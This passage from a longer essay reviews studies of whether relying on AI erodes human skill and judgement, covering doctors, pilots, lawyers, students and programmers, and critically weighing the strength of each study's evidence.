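After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but either could still have lost some skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one is still possible. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and the improvement that might be expected in that time could hide a loss. Some of them also did only a few colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

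Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. A temporary loss would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of ability. In experiments that Budzyń and colleagues describe, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

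Another, simpler explanation may be that the Norwegian study ignored growths smaller than 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. If AI mainly makes doctors less alert to the smallest growths, the loss would appear in the Polish figures and not in the Norwegian ones. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

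Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a longer period. They tracked detection for three years at a single centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates stayed about the same. However, doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, also notes that the team included developers of the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group wrote that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, participants and method to support firm conclusions.

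### Three randomised experiments

Random assignment solves the main problem with the Polish study, because the groups should then differ only in whether they had AI. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the result just by typing "answer?". The control group had no assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three test problems. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers and they faced no penalty for mistakes, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping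 as a sign of giving up.

The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and leaves out the skipped problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Solved, of those attempted (AI group / control) |
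|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| 2. Fractions, better controls | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, since someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. The AI group therefore kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used that test to decide whom to exclude. They removed similar shares of both groups, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

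The evidence on giving up is also less consistent than the paper's title suggests. People who had used AI skipped problems more often in all three experiments, but in the second, the largest, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Giving up doesn't fully explain the lower scores, because the AI groups also solved fewer of the problems they attempted.

Liu and colleagues found that the harm in the second experiment was concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers outright. They made up 61% of the AI group, solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. This suggests that the harm depends mainly on how people use AI.

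But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 12% who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Both groups had practised without help, so the difference probably reflects who chose not to use the assistant. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have done poorly partly because they were less skilled or determined to begin with. The groups had scored about the same on the earlier test, but it consisted of three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

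The sessions lasted about 10 to 15 minutes. Adults do not forget how to add fractions in that time, so the experiments are better evidence of missed practice and reduced effort than of lost ability. The control group had just solved a run of similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many in the AI group had only copied answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers also make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. They tested people immediately after taking the AI away and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use. Participants also had nothing at stake, so they had less reason to persist than a doctor or an engineer would.

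### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the flying was automated. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding which navigational step came next. Trattner likewise lists navigation and recalling procedures as the skills that faded most.

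This differs from the pattern Bainbridge described in process plants, where physical control was among the first skills operators lost. Another study of pilots, by Haslbeck and Hoermann in 2016, is closer to her view. Budzyń and his co-authors cite it in their reply to the letters, and it found that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. If Casner and colleagues are right, though, the implications for judgement are worse, because keeping track of a situation and deciding what to do next are closer to judgement than holding an aircraft level is. But they tested pilots in a single simulator session, which shows what the pilots found hard at the time, not how well they could navigate ten years earlier.

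The clearest example of skill loss comes from accounting. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had once done the work themselves but had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software was not AI, and the tasks followed rules that someone could presumably relearn from a manual.

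### Workers who kept or gained skill

Some workers have become better at working alone after using AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. When the tool went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes the study as "consistent with learning". That wording is fair because the agents were also gaining ordinary experience in the job, which could explain some of the improvement.

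The assistant drew on data from the company's most productive agents, and less skilled agents benefited most from it. Its suggestions showed agents roughly how an expert would answer each customer, and agents could remember good answers and use them again. Customers' problems were also fairly stable, so what an agent learned in one month was still useful in the next.

Patent lawyers' work takes more judgement, because they have to describe an invention broadly enough to protect it but narrowly enough that the patent survives a challenge. In a 2026 trial described by the newsletter The Signal, the economist David Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms access to AI for three months, then tested everyone without it. The AI group scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average lawyer in the AI group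 did better than about 63% of the control group.

This is stronger evidence than the support-centre study because the control group kept working as lawyers over the same three months. On average, then, lawyers who used AI learned more than they would have from their usual work. Some of the gain may have come from teaching, since the AI came with training in how to use it for patent drafting, according to Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Google employees were among the investigators.

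The average combines different results for senior and junior lawyers. On the unaided test, seniors who had used AI did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who hadn't. Juniors gained the most while using AI, but as a group they did not keep that advantage. Compared with the control group, more of them did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn from AI in this way. Three months with AI seems to have improved the judgement of lawyers who already had that foundation, but whether novices can build it while using AI is a separate question.

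### What separates the cases

Experience alone does not explain who loses skill. It seems to have helped the senior lawyers and the doctors with high detection rates in the three-year study. But the Polish doctors' detection fell despite their decades of experience, and the less skilled support agents benefited most.

A better explanation is that people keep a skill if they still do the part of the task that exercises it. A support agent has to read the suggested reply and decide whether it suits the customer. A lawyer who uses AI to criticise a draft still has to decide which criticisms are right. But people who copied the answers to fraction problems did none of the arithmetic, and the accountants had left their routine tasks to software for years. Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern within one group of pilots. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did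 worse on the cognitive tasks. Trattner also cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that the effects of automation depend on how much of a task it takes over and at what stage.

Skill loss probably also depends on what the AI shows people. They can learn from a well-drafted patent claim or a good reply to a customer. A box around a growth shows the doctor where to look this time, but not how to search the rest of the bowel.

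No experiment has tested these explanations directly, and the studies differ in many other ways, including how long people used the tool. The studies in which people kept or gained skill mostly covered months, or up to three years for the Japanese doctors, while the accountants had gone more than a decade without practice. The medical AI could also do only one job, so doctors still had to do the rest of the examination. By contrast, a lawyer can ask a general AI either to criticise her draft or to write one for her, and she has less reason to write her own as the AI's drafts improve.

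## Do people who learn with AI still learn to judge for themselves?

The senior patent lawyers who gained from three months with AI had already learned to draft patents without it. A lawyer who has AI from her first day at work may never do the drafting that taught them. The second condition for collapse also applies to her.

Never learning a skill may matter more than losing one. People who have lost a skill, like the accountants, can refresh it with practice, but people who never had it may not notice that it is missing and have to learn it from the beginning, ideally from someone who still has it. If no newcomer learns the skill, the people who could teach it become scarcer even if nobody forgets anything. With 40-year careers, about a quarter of a profession's original skilled members would retire every decade.

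Checking an AI's work may depend on skills that people learn by doing the work themselves. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Wharton professor Hamsa Bastani worries that people who lean on AI won't build the basic skills they need to use it well. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) makes a similar point about programmers. Less experienced workers tend to gain the most from AI, but they should also be learning fastest, and someone who has never learned to find faults in code would struggle to supervise an AI that writes it. Not every skill matters in this way. Few people now learn to use a slide rule, and there is no sign that this has made people's judgement worse.

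### When AI does the practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known evidence of harm, from an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

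The researchers randomly decided what each class could use during practice. The control group had only their notes and textbook, a second group had a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had a guided tutor running on the same model. The tutor had instructions to give hints but not answers, along with the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. In the table, each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

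| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. Because the control group's score was low, that gap was 5.4 marks out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 mark to about 10. Students who had practised with the tutor did about as well as the control group, so their large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

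*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, examines whether the chatbot's mistakes caused the loss. When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Students did worse in practice on problems that it often got wrong. But its errors of logic, by far the most common kind, made no clear difference on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues think the more likely cause is that students used the chatbot as a "crutch", asking for answers and skipping the thinking, much like the people in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments who asked for answers outright. If they are right, a more accurate AI would not remove the harm and might even add to it, because students who copied its answers would seldom meet an error that made them stop and think.

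The students didn't notice the loss. Those with the plain chatbot did not believe they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor believed they had done significantly better. A student who can't tell that she is learning less has no reason to study differently. However, each exam came straight after practice, so the experiment shows what students learned in a single session, not what they would have known at the end of the year.

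Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among adults, most of them freelance or professional software developers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

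The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a difference that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. They also didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap was largest on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), which is the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's work. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

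Screen recordings showed that people had used the assistant in six ways.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
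| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The average across these 24 people is about 51%, which would put the control group at roughly 66%. The 12 who used AI to understand the code averaged 69%, about as good as people without it, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose how to use the assistant, the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. General programming experience doesn't seem to have prevented the gap between people with and without AI. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and at every level of experience the people with AI scored lower on average.

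Shen and Tamkin studied a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which is now an old-fashioned way to program with AI. They expect a larger loss from AI agents that do a whole task with little prompting, because writing a good question already requires some thought about the problem.

They also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings.

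### Students whom nobody is watching

If paid volunteers in an experiment won't refrain from using AI, students doing homework probably won't either. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this on ALEKS, an online platform for learning maths. They couldn't see who used AI, so they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot within seconds, with graph problems, which are harder to give to one because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. A change in the curriculum or in the ability of new students should affect both kinds of problem, but ChatGPT should mostly affect the word problems.

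In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable fall among fifth-graders. Older students do more of their work alone, so we would expect this pattern if students were copying answers. On a placement test that hundreds of American colleges use, the time students spent answering word problems also fell when they took the test unsupervised, but not when they were supervised.

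To find out whether students had learned less, the researchers used 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests from 2020 to 2025. The odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would give the same student about a 74% chance. Weaker students or worse teaching could explain the fall but not the rise. AI explains both, since students can copy from it when they practise and in unsupervised tests, but not in supervised ones.

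The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The study times and test results also come from different sets of students, so nobody knows whether those who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. Placement tests measure years of schooling as well as practice on the platform. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Even so, this is the best sign that the loss found in short experiments also occurs in ordinary study over several years.

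### When AI explains

Contractor and Reyes got a very different result with ChatGPT without special safeguards. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students averaged 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. On a surprise test a week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead. The essays they wrote without AI that same day scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the other group's.

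The gains a week later could be due to chance (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essays). Some of the immediate gain may also have come from cheating, because students with access to AI broke the rules of the first test more often. Without the students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so cheating can't explain the later gains.

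Among the students who used AI, 61% only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and they kept most of their advantage on the test. Another 9%, or about six people, only had it write for them. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were slightly below the control group's. Their test scores were lower too, but with only about six people, neither result is strong evidence.

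Contractor and Reyes explain this with a model in which AI has two effects. As a tutor, it helps students learn more from each minute of reading, so they read more. It can also act as a ghostwriter, producing a good essay whether or not the student understands the subject, which gives students less reason to read or write. In their experiment, the tutoring effect was larger on average than the ghostwriting effect, and students with AI spent more of their time reading and searching and less of it writing.

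Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also found a benefit (0.23 standard deviations) among 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students who could use an AI tutor from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first. This counts against concluding from the Turkish experiment that students always learn more when a designer restricts the AI.

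Schools tried AI tutors for longer periods in two trials published in 2026, with mixed results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the more successful trial, which involved 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. Teachers introduced each lesson, had students work in pairs with the AI, and then led a discussion. These classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to lift a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

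The tutor gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages. The share of questions asking for solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last, according to *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). So the students didn't drift towards copying, at least over two months with a teacher in the room. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used the tutor. The trial also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the new lesson format, since the other classes carried on with their usual lessons.

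The Tennessee trial was longer and found a smaller effect. In *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), students at 18 middle schools practised maths on the website Khan Academy during remedial sessions, with an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. Over two years, assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. *One Click Away* notes that Khan Academy produces similar gains without AI. According to Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors*, students mostly ignored the tutor, asked it about other things or tried to make it give them the answers. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could learn well from it, but most students don't use it that way.

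### Why the results disagree

Across 14 other experiments that tested learners without AI, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This is evidence against the idea that learning with AI generally stops people from learning. But many of these experiments used tutors that researchers had designed to teach, and an average is weak evidence about students who use AI to avoid the work.

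How people use AI probably explains much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners to do more of the thinking, for example by having the AI withhold answers or requiring the learners to take notes. Steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations in four of the experiments and made no clear difference in the other two. These experiments are stronger evidence than comparisons between people who chose how to use AI, such as Shen and Tamkin's six groups.

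Whether people learn may depend on whether they try before they ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone, then had 20 minutes in which some of them could request help, then worked alone again. They lost a fraction of a point for each request, which revealed where one object belonged. The helper was a simulation that always gave the right position, so the experiment did not test the effects of explanations or mistakes.

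People improved whether or not help was available. Those with the cheapest help improved by 1.32 correct placements a minute, compared with 1.95 for those who couldn't get any, but this difference could easily be due to chance. How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. The share of time they spent working on a puzzle before asking did, but only barely (the interval for its effect runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate). If Wu and colleagues are right, someone who struggles with a problem and then gets help may learn about as much as someone who never asks. Fischer and colleagues found no benefit from making students start alone, but their students were reading a text rather than attempting a problem. A reader stuck on the first page may do better to ask at once.

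How much AI helps also depends on how long students study. Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment in a laboratory where students had little else to do, so those with AI studied for as long as everyone else. At home they could have finished early. The control group's average score rose by about 26 points between the test at the start and the one after studying, and access to AI added another 7, or about 28% more learning in the same time. If students with AI cut their study time by 27%, as on ALEKS, and learned in proportion to the time they spent, they would learn about 7% less than students without it (1.28 × 0.73 ≈ 0.93). This is only an illustration, but it shows how students could learn faster with AI and still end up knowing less. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

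Guidance from teachers might explain why Sierra Leone's students gained more than Tennessee's. Both AI tutors mostly withheld answers, but in Sierra Leone the teacher built the lesson around the AI, while students in Tennessee could choose not to use it. Refusing to do students' work stops them from handing it to the tutor, but it can't make them want to learn. The trials also differed in country, length and students. The Tennessee students were low performers, and in Sierra Leone those who started with stronger maths gained the most.

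Some learners have a strong reason to practise properly because they will have to compete without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users can practise there with AI, but the most prestigious contests ban it in both qualifying rounds and supervised finals. As a sign of possible AI use, Yao looked for a pattern of more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections in users' practice records. After ChatGPT's release, users who had never reached the top contests improved more slowly if they showed more of this pattern. For each standard deviation increase in the pattern, their rating gain was smaller by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached those contests, the pattern had no significant association with improvement. Recent entrants who moved further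 towards the pattern did slightly better in one of the contests, though that result is borderline (p = 0.055).

Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who use it in place of practice. The contests may also motivate people to practise properly, but Yao can't separate this effect from selection. Yao also infers AI use from records that a naturally gifted programmer might produce without AI. Yao compares the case with chess. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to choose their own moves, and a 2023 study by Gaessler and Piezunka found that training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year.

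The studies also tested different things. The Turkish exam repeated the kinds of problem that students had just practised, so skipping the practice hurt their results. Contractor and Reyes tested facts and explanations, which a chatbot is good at supplying. This could plausibly explain the opposite results, but *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies by type of test, length or learning task. Such comparisons can miss real differences when studies vary in many other ways. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that researchers have not used randomised experiments to test the possible explanations for the Turkish students' and customer-support agents' results against one another.

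### How little of this is judgement

Almost all of these tests had right answers. A student can remember how gene editing works or solve an algebra problem without reaching a conclusion that no rule settles. Judgement often requires this kind of knowledge, so losing it would matter, but someone can have plenty of it and still judge badly.

The essays in Contractor and Reyes's experiment come closest to testing whether students could form a view. For one prompt, students had to choose the most serious of three barriers to carbon capture and defend their choice. When students wrote essays without AI a week later, those who had learned with it had their largest lead in use of evidence, at 0.35 standard deviations. This is encouraging, but writing a good essay on a recently studied topic doesn't show that a student could find the flaw in an AI's argument. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions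 come closer to testing that skill, and the AI group did worst on them. Autor's trial tested professional judgement most directly, and its results for junior lawyers were mixed.

AI may also change which questions beginners think about. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to write a piece of code. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall software design. These questions take the most judgement. Juniors may now reach them sooner, but possibly without the understanding that senior colleagues gained from years of simpler problems.

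Developers at Microsoft gave a more hopeful account in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, a survey of 331 people (Choudhuri, 2026). More than a third described doing work with AI that they couldn't do before, and developers reported learning new skills. But Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the missing judgement. Their own accounts can't establish whether they are able to, since the Turkish students were also confident that AI hadn't harmed their learning.

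A direct test would follow beginners, such as trainee radiologists, throughout their training, with only some of them using AI. At the end, both groups would interpret ambiguous scans alone, look for faults in an AI's readings and decide which patients needed a biopsy. The Tennessee trial, the longest controlled trial so far, lasted two years and measured school maths.

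## Would the loss reach every kind of judgement?

The third condition for collapse is that the loss reaches every kind of judgement. Researchers have mostly tested people on the same kind of task they had used AI for. Budzyń and colleagues found that Polish doctors detected fewer growths without AI after they had started using it, but did not test whether those doctors had also become worse at choosing a treatment, hiring a nurse or reading a newspaper. The loss could reach every kind of judgement in two very different ways.

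The loss could reach every kind of judgement in two ways. One is spillover. Many tasks may draw on a shared faculty, such as attention or the willingness to think hard. If that faculty weakened through disuse at work, people would also judge less well at home, even on questions they had never put to an AI. The other is wholesale delegation, in which people hand over every kind of task at once and lose each skill separately.

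A programmer might let AI write all her code but still choose her own investments. Her judgement about investments should suffer if spillover from coding is strong, but if spillover is weak, it is safe until she hands those decisions over too.

How much people delegate matters more than whether the loss spills over to tasks they still do themselves, unless that spillover is strong. Suppose someone loses 30% of her skill at any task she hands over for several years, and a tenth of her average loss across all tasks spills over to those she still does. If she hands over half her tasks, her average loss from disuse is 15%, and her skill at the other half falls by only 1.5%. If she hands over 90% of her tasks, her average loss is 27% even without spillover. These figures are invented, but they show that skill can decline across most tasks even if those tasks don't depend on a shared general faculty.

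### How far skills carry over

Psychologists use "transfer" to mean the effect of practice at one task on performance at another. Trattner, drawing on a 2002 taxonomy by Barnett and Ceci, distinguishes near transfer, where the new task resembles the old one in subject and kind of evidence, from far transfer, where people have to apply the same strategy to a different subject. Spillover could cause a collapse only if skill loss also spread from one subject to another, as in far transfer.

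Getting better at one skill usually does little for unrelated ones. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, partly by treating them as running times, but he could still remember only about six letters. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviews research on chess, music and memory training. The benefits for other abilities were small, and almost disappeared when researchers compared trainees with people who had spent the time on another activity.

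These studies measured gains, and losses might not follow the same pattern. Still, if learning chess does little to improve a person's reasoning in other areas, giving up chess is unlikely to harm that reasoning much.

The evidence on schooling is harder to reconcile with this picture. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. A student who let an AI do most of her thinking for a decade might therefore lose more than skill at particular school subjects. But an earlier study by Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) suggests that education improves a range of specific skills rather than a general ability underlying them. Children practise many skills at school, such as reading, arithmetic and argument,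 so the broad benefit of schooling could be the sum of many narrow ones. If so, someone who delegated all of these tasks to an AI would suffer a broad loss even if the decline of one skill did not weaken the others.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, show mathematically how a loss could spread. They divide the mind into fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill gained through learning. In their equations, each changes at a rate that depends on the levels of both, and AI can strengthen or weaken these links. The link from fluid to crystallised intelligence comes from an old idea in psychology, that people use their reasoning ability to learn. If AI use weakened that link, people would learn less in every subject, even if they could reason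 as well as before.

The model treats all reasoning about new problems as one quantity, so it assumes the shared faculty that the transfer research casts doubt on. Its equations also allow AI to raise both kinds of intelligence. Jolakoski and colleagues describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis, and note that few studies have followed users of generative AI for long.

### Studies cited for a general decline

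The survey of 666 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites is from Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025). People in the United Kingdom who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking, and Gerlich concludes that they had handed over more of their thinking. We would expect this kind of link between general AI use and general critical thinking if spillover were happening.

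However, all eight of the survey's items on critical thinking ask people to describe themselves, for example by saying how often they compare sources or how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. Gerlich names an established test of critical thinking as one of his sources, but the survey didn't test anyone's thinking. A careless person who overestimates her abilities could therefore score higher than a careful person who knows her limits.

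Four of those eight items also mention AI. One, for example, is about whether the person questions the assumptions behind information from AI tools. People who distrust AI will tend to score well on these items and also to use AI less, so some of the correlation would appear even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. The survey also counted virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as "AI tools", and people can use these all day without handing over much reasoning.

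The paper also gives two different figures for the correlation between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. The weaker correlation fits the rest of the paper better. A correlation of −0.68 would mean that AI use alone accounted for 46% of the variation in scores (0.68² ≈ 0.46), but Gerlich's regression, which includes AI use, education and several other factors, accounts for only 24%. He recruited volunteers through social media, and nearly half of them had doctorates, so they were far from typical.

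In an experiment reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 adults write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while EEG electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical activity in the brain. People without tools showed the strongest connectivity, meaning activity in different parts of the brain was most closely linked. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who switched from ChatGPT to no tools showed reduced connectivity, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were not fully engaged.

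The study attracted wide publicity, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into it. The most detailed criticism is a comment on the paper by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), who calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people, nearly three times as many as took part. They also point out that the paper contradicts itself about the fourth session. One passage reports that people who switched from ChatGPT to no tools quoted their essays more accurately than people who switched the other way, while the discussion reports the opposite.

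The search-engine group's results are also a problem for the idea that handing over more work does more harm. Its members had outside help, yet they could quote their essays about as well as people who had none. Perhaps ChatGPT users quoted badly only because they had written less of the text themselves. Stanković and colleagues note that weaker connectivity does not necessarily mean less thinking, because it can also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation.

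For the question of spillover, though, the study's size matters less than the fact that every session involved writing an essay. Even if all the results held up in a group ten times as large, they would show only that people engage less with essays when a machine helps to write them, and perhaps for a while afterwards. To detect spillover, Kosmyna and colleagues would have had to give the ChatGPT group an unrelated task, such as judging a witness's honesty or planning a budget, and compare its performance with the other groups'.

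American test scores started falling too early for chatbots to be the cause, which weakens them as large-scale evidence of harm from AI. In the US government's National Assessment of Educational Progress, the average score of 13-year-olds fell by 5 points in maths and 3 in reading between 2012 and 2020, on a 500-point scale. Those pupils took the later test before the pandemic closed their schools and about three years before ChatGPT's release. So something other than AI can lower scores in both subjects at once, and it may still be lowering them. Anyone who blames AI for a later fall has to show that scores fell faster than the earlier trend would predict, or fell most among the pupils who used AI most.

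### Persistence and confidence

The transfer research concerns skills, but a habit or an attitude might spread more easily between tasks. Persistence is a plausible candidate, because nearly every difficult judgement requires people to keep thinking after their first idea fails. In *Learned Industriousness* (1992), Eisenberger reviewed experiments in which people and animals rewarded for hard effort at one task later worked harder at another. If a willingness to work hard can spread between tasks, the expectation of getting answers without effort might spread too.

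Liu and colleagues found that people who had just used AI skipped more problems, but they tested each person on the same kind of problem the AI had helped with. Researchers could test for spillover to other tasks with a small change to the experiment. One group would do fractions with AI and another without it, then both would do reading comprehension without AI, and researchers would compare how soon they gave up.

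Overconfidence may also spread from one subject to others. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had some participants look up answers to questions online. Those participants then rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated subjects, which they hadn't looked up, than people who hadn't searched. They seem to have mistaken access to the internet for their own knowledge. Someone who overrates her knowledge like this sees less reason to check an answer in any subject. This is the clearest sign of spillover in the evidence considered here, but it shows overconfidence, which an unexpected failure can correct, rather than a loss of the ability to check.

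### Whether checking carries over

People's ability to check answers seems to depend heavily on the subject. A lawyer notices a bad contract clause because she knows contract law, and that knowledge won't help her with a chest scan. If people did lose the ability to check answers in general, though, every other judgement they made with AI would be at risk.

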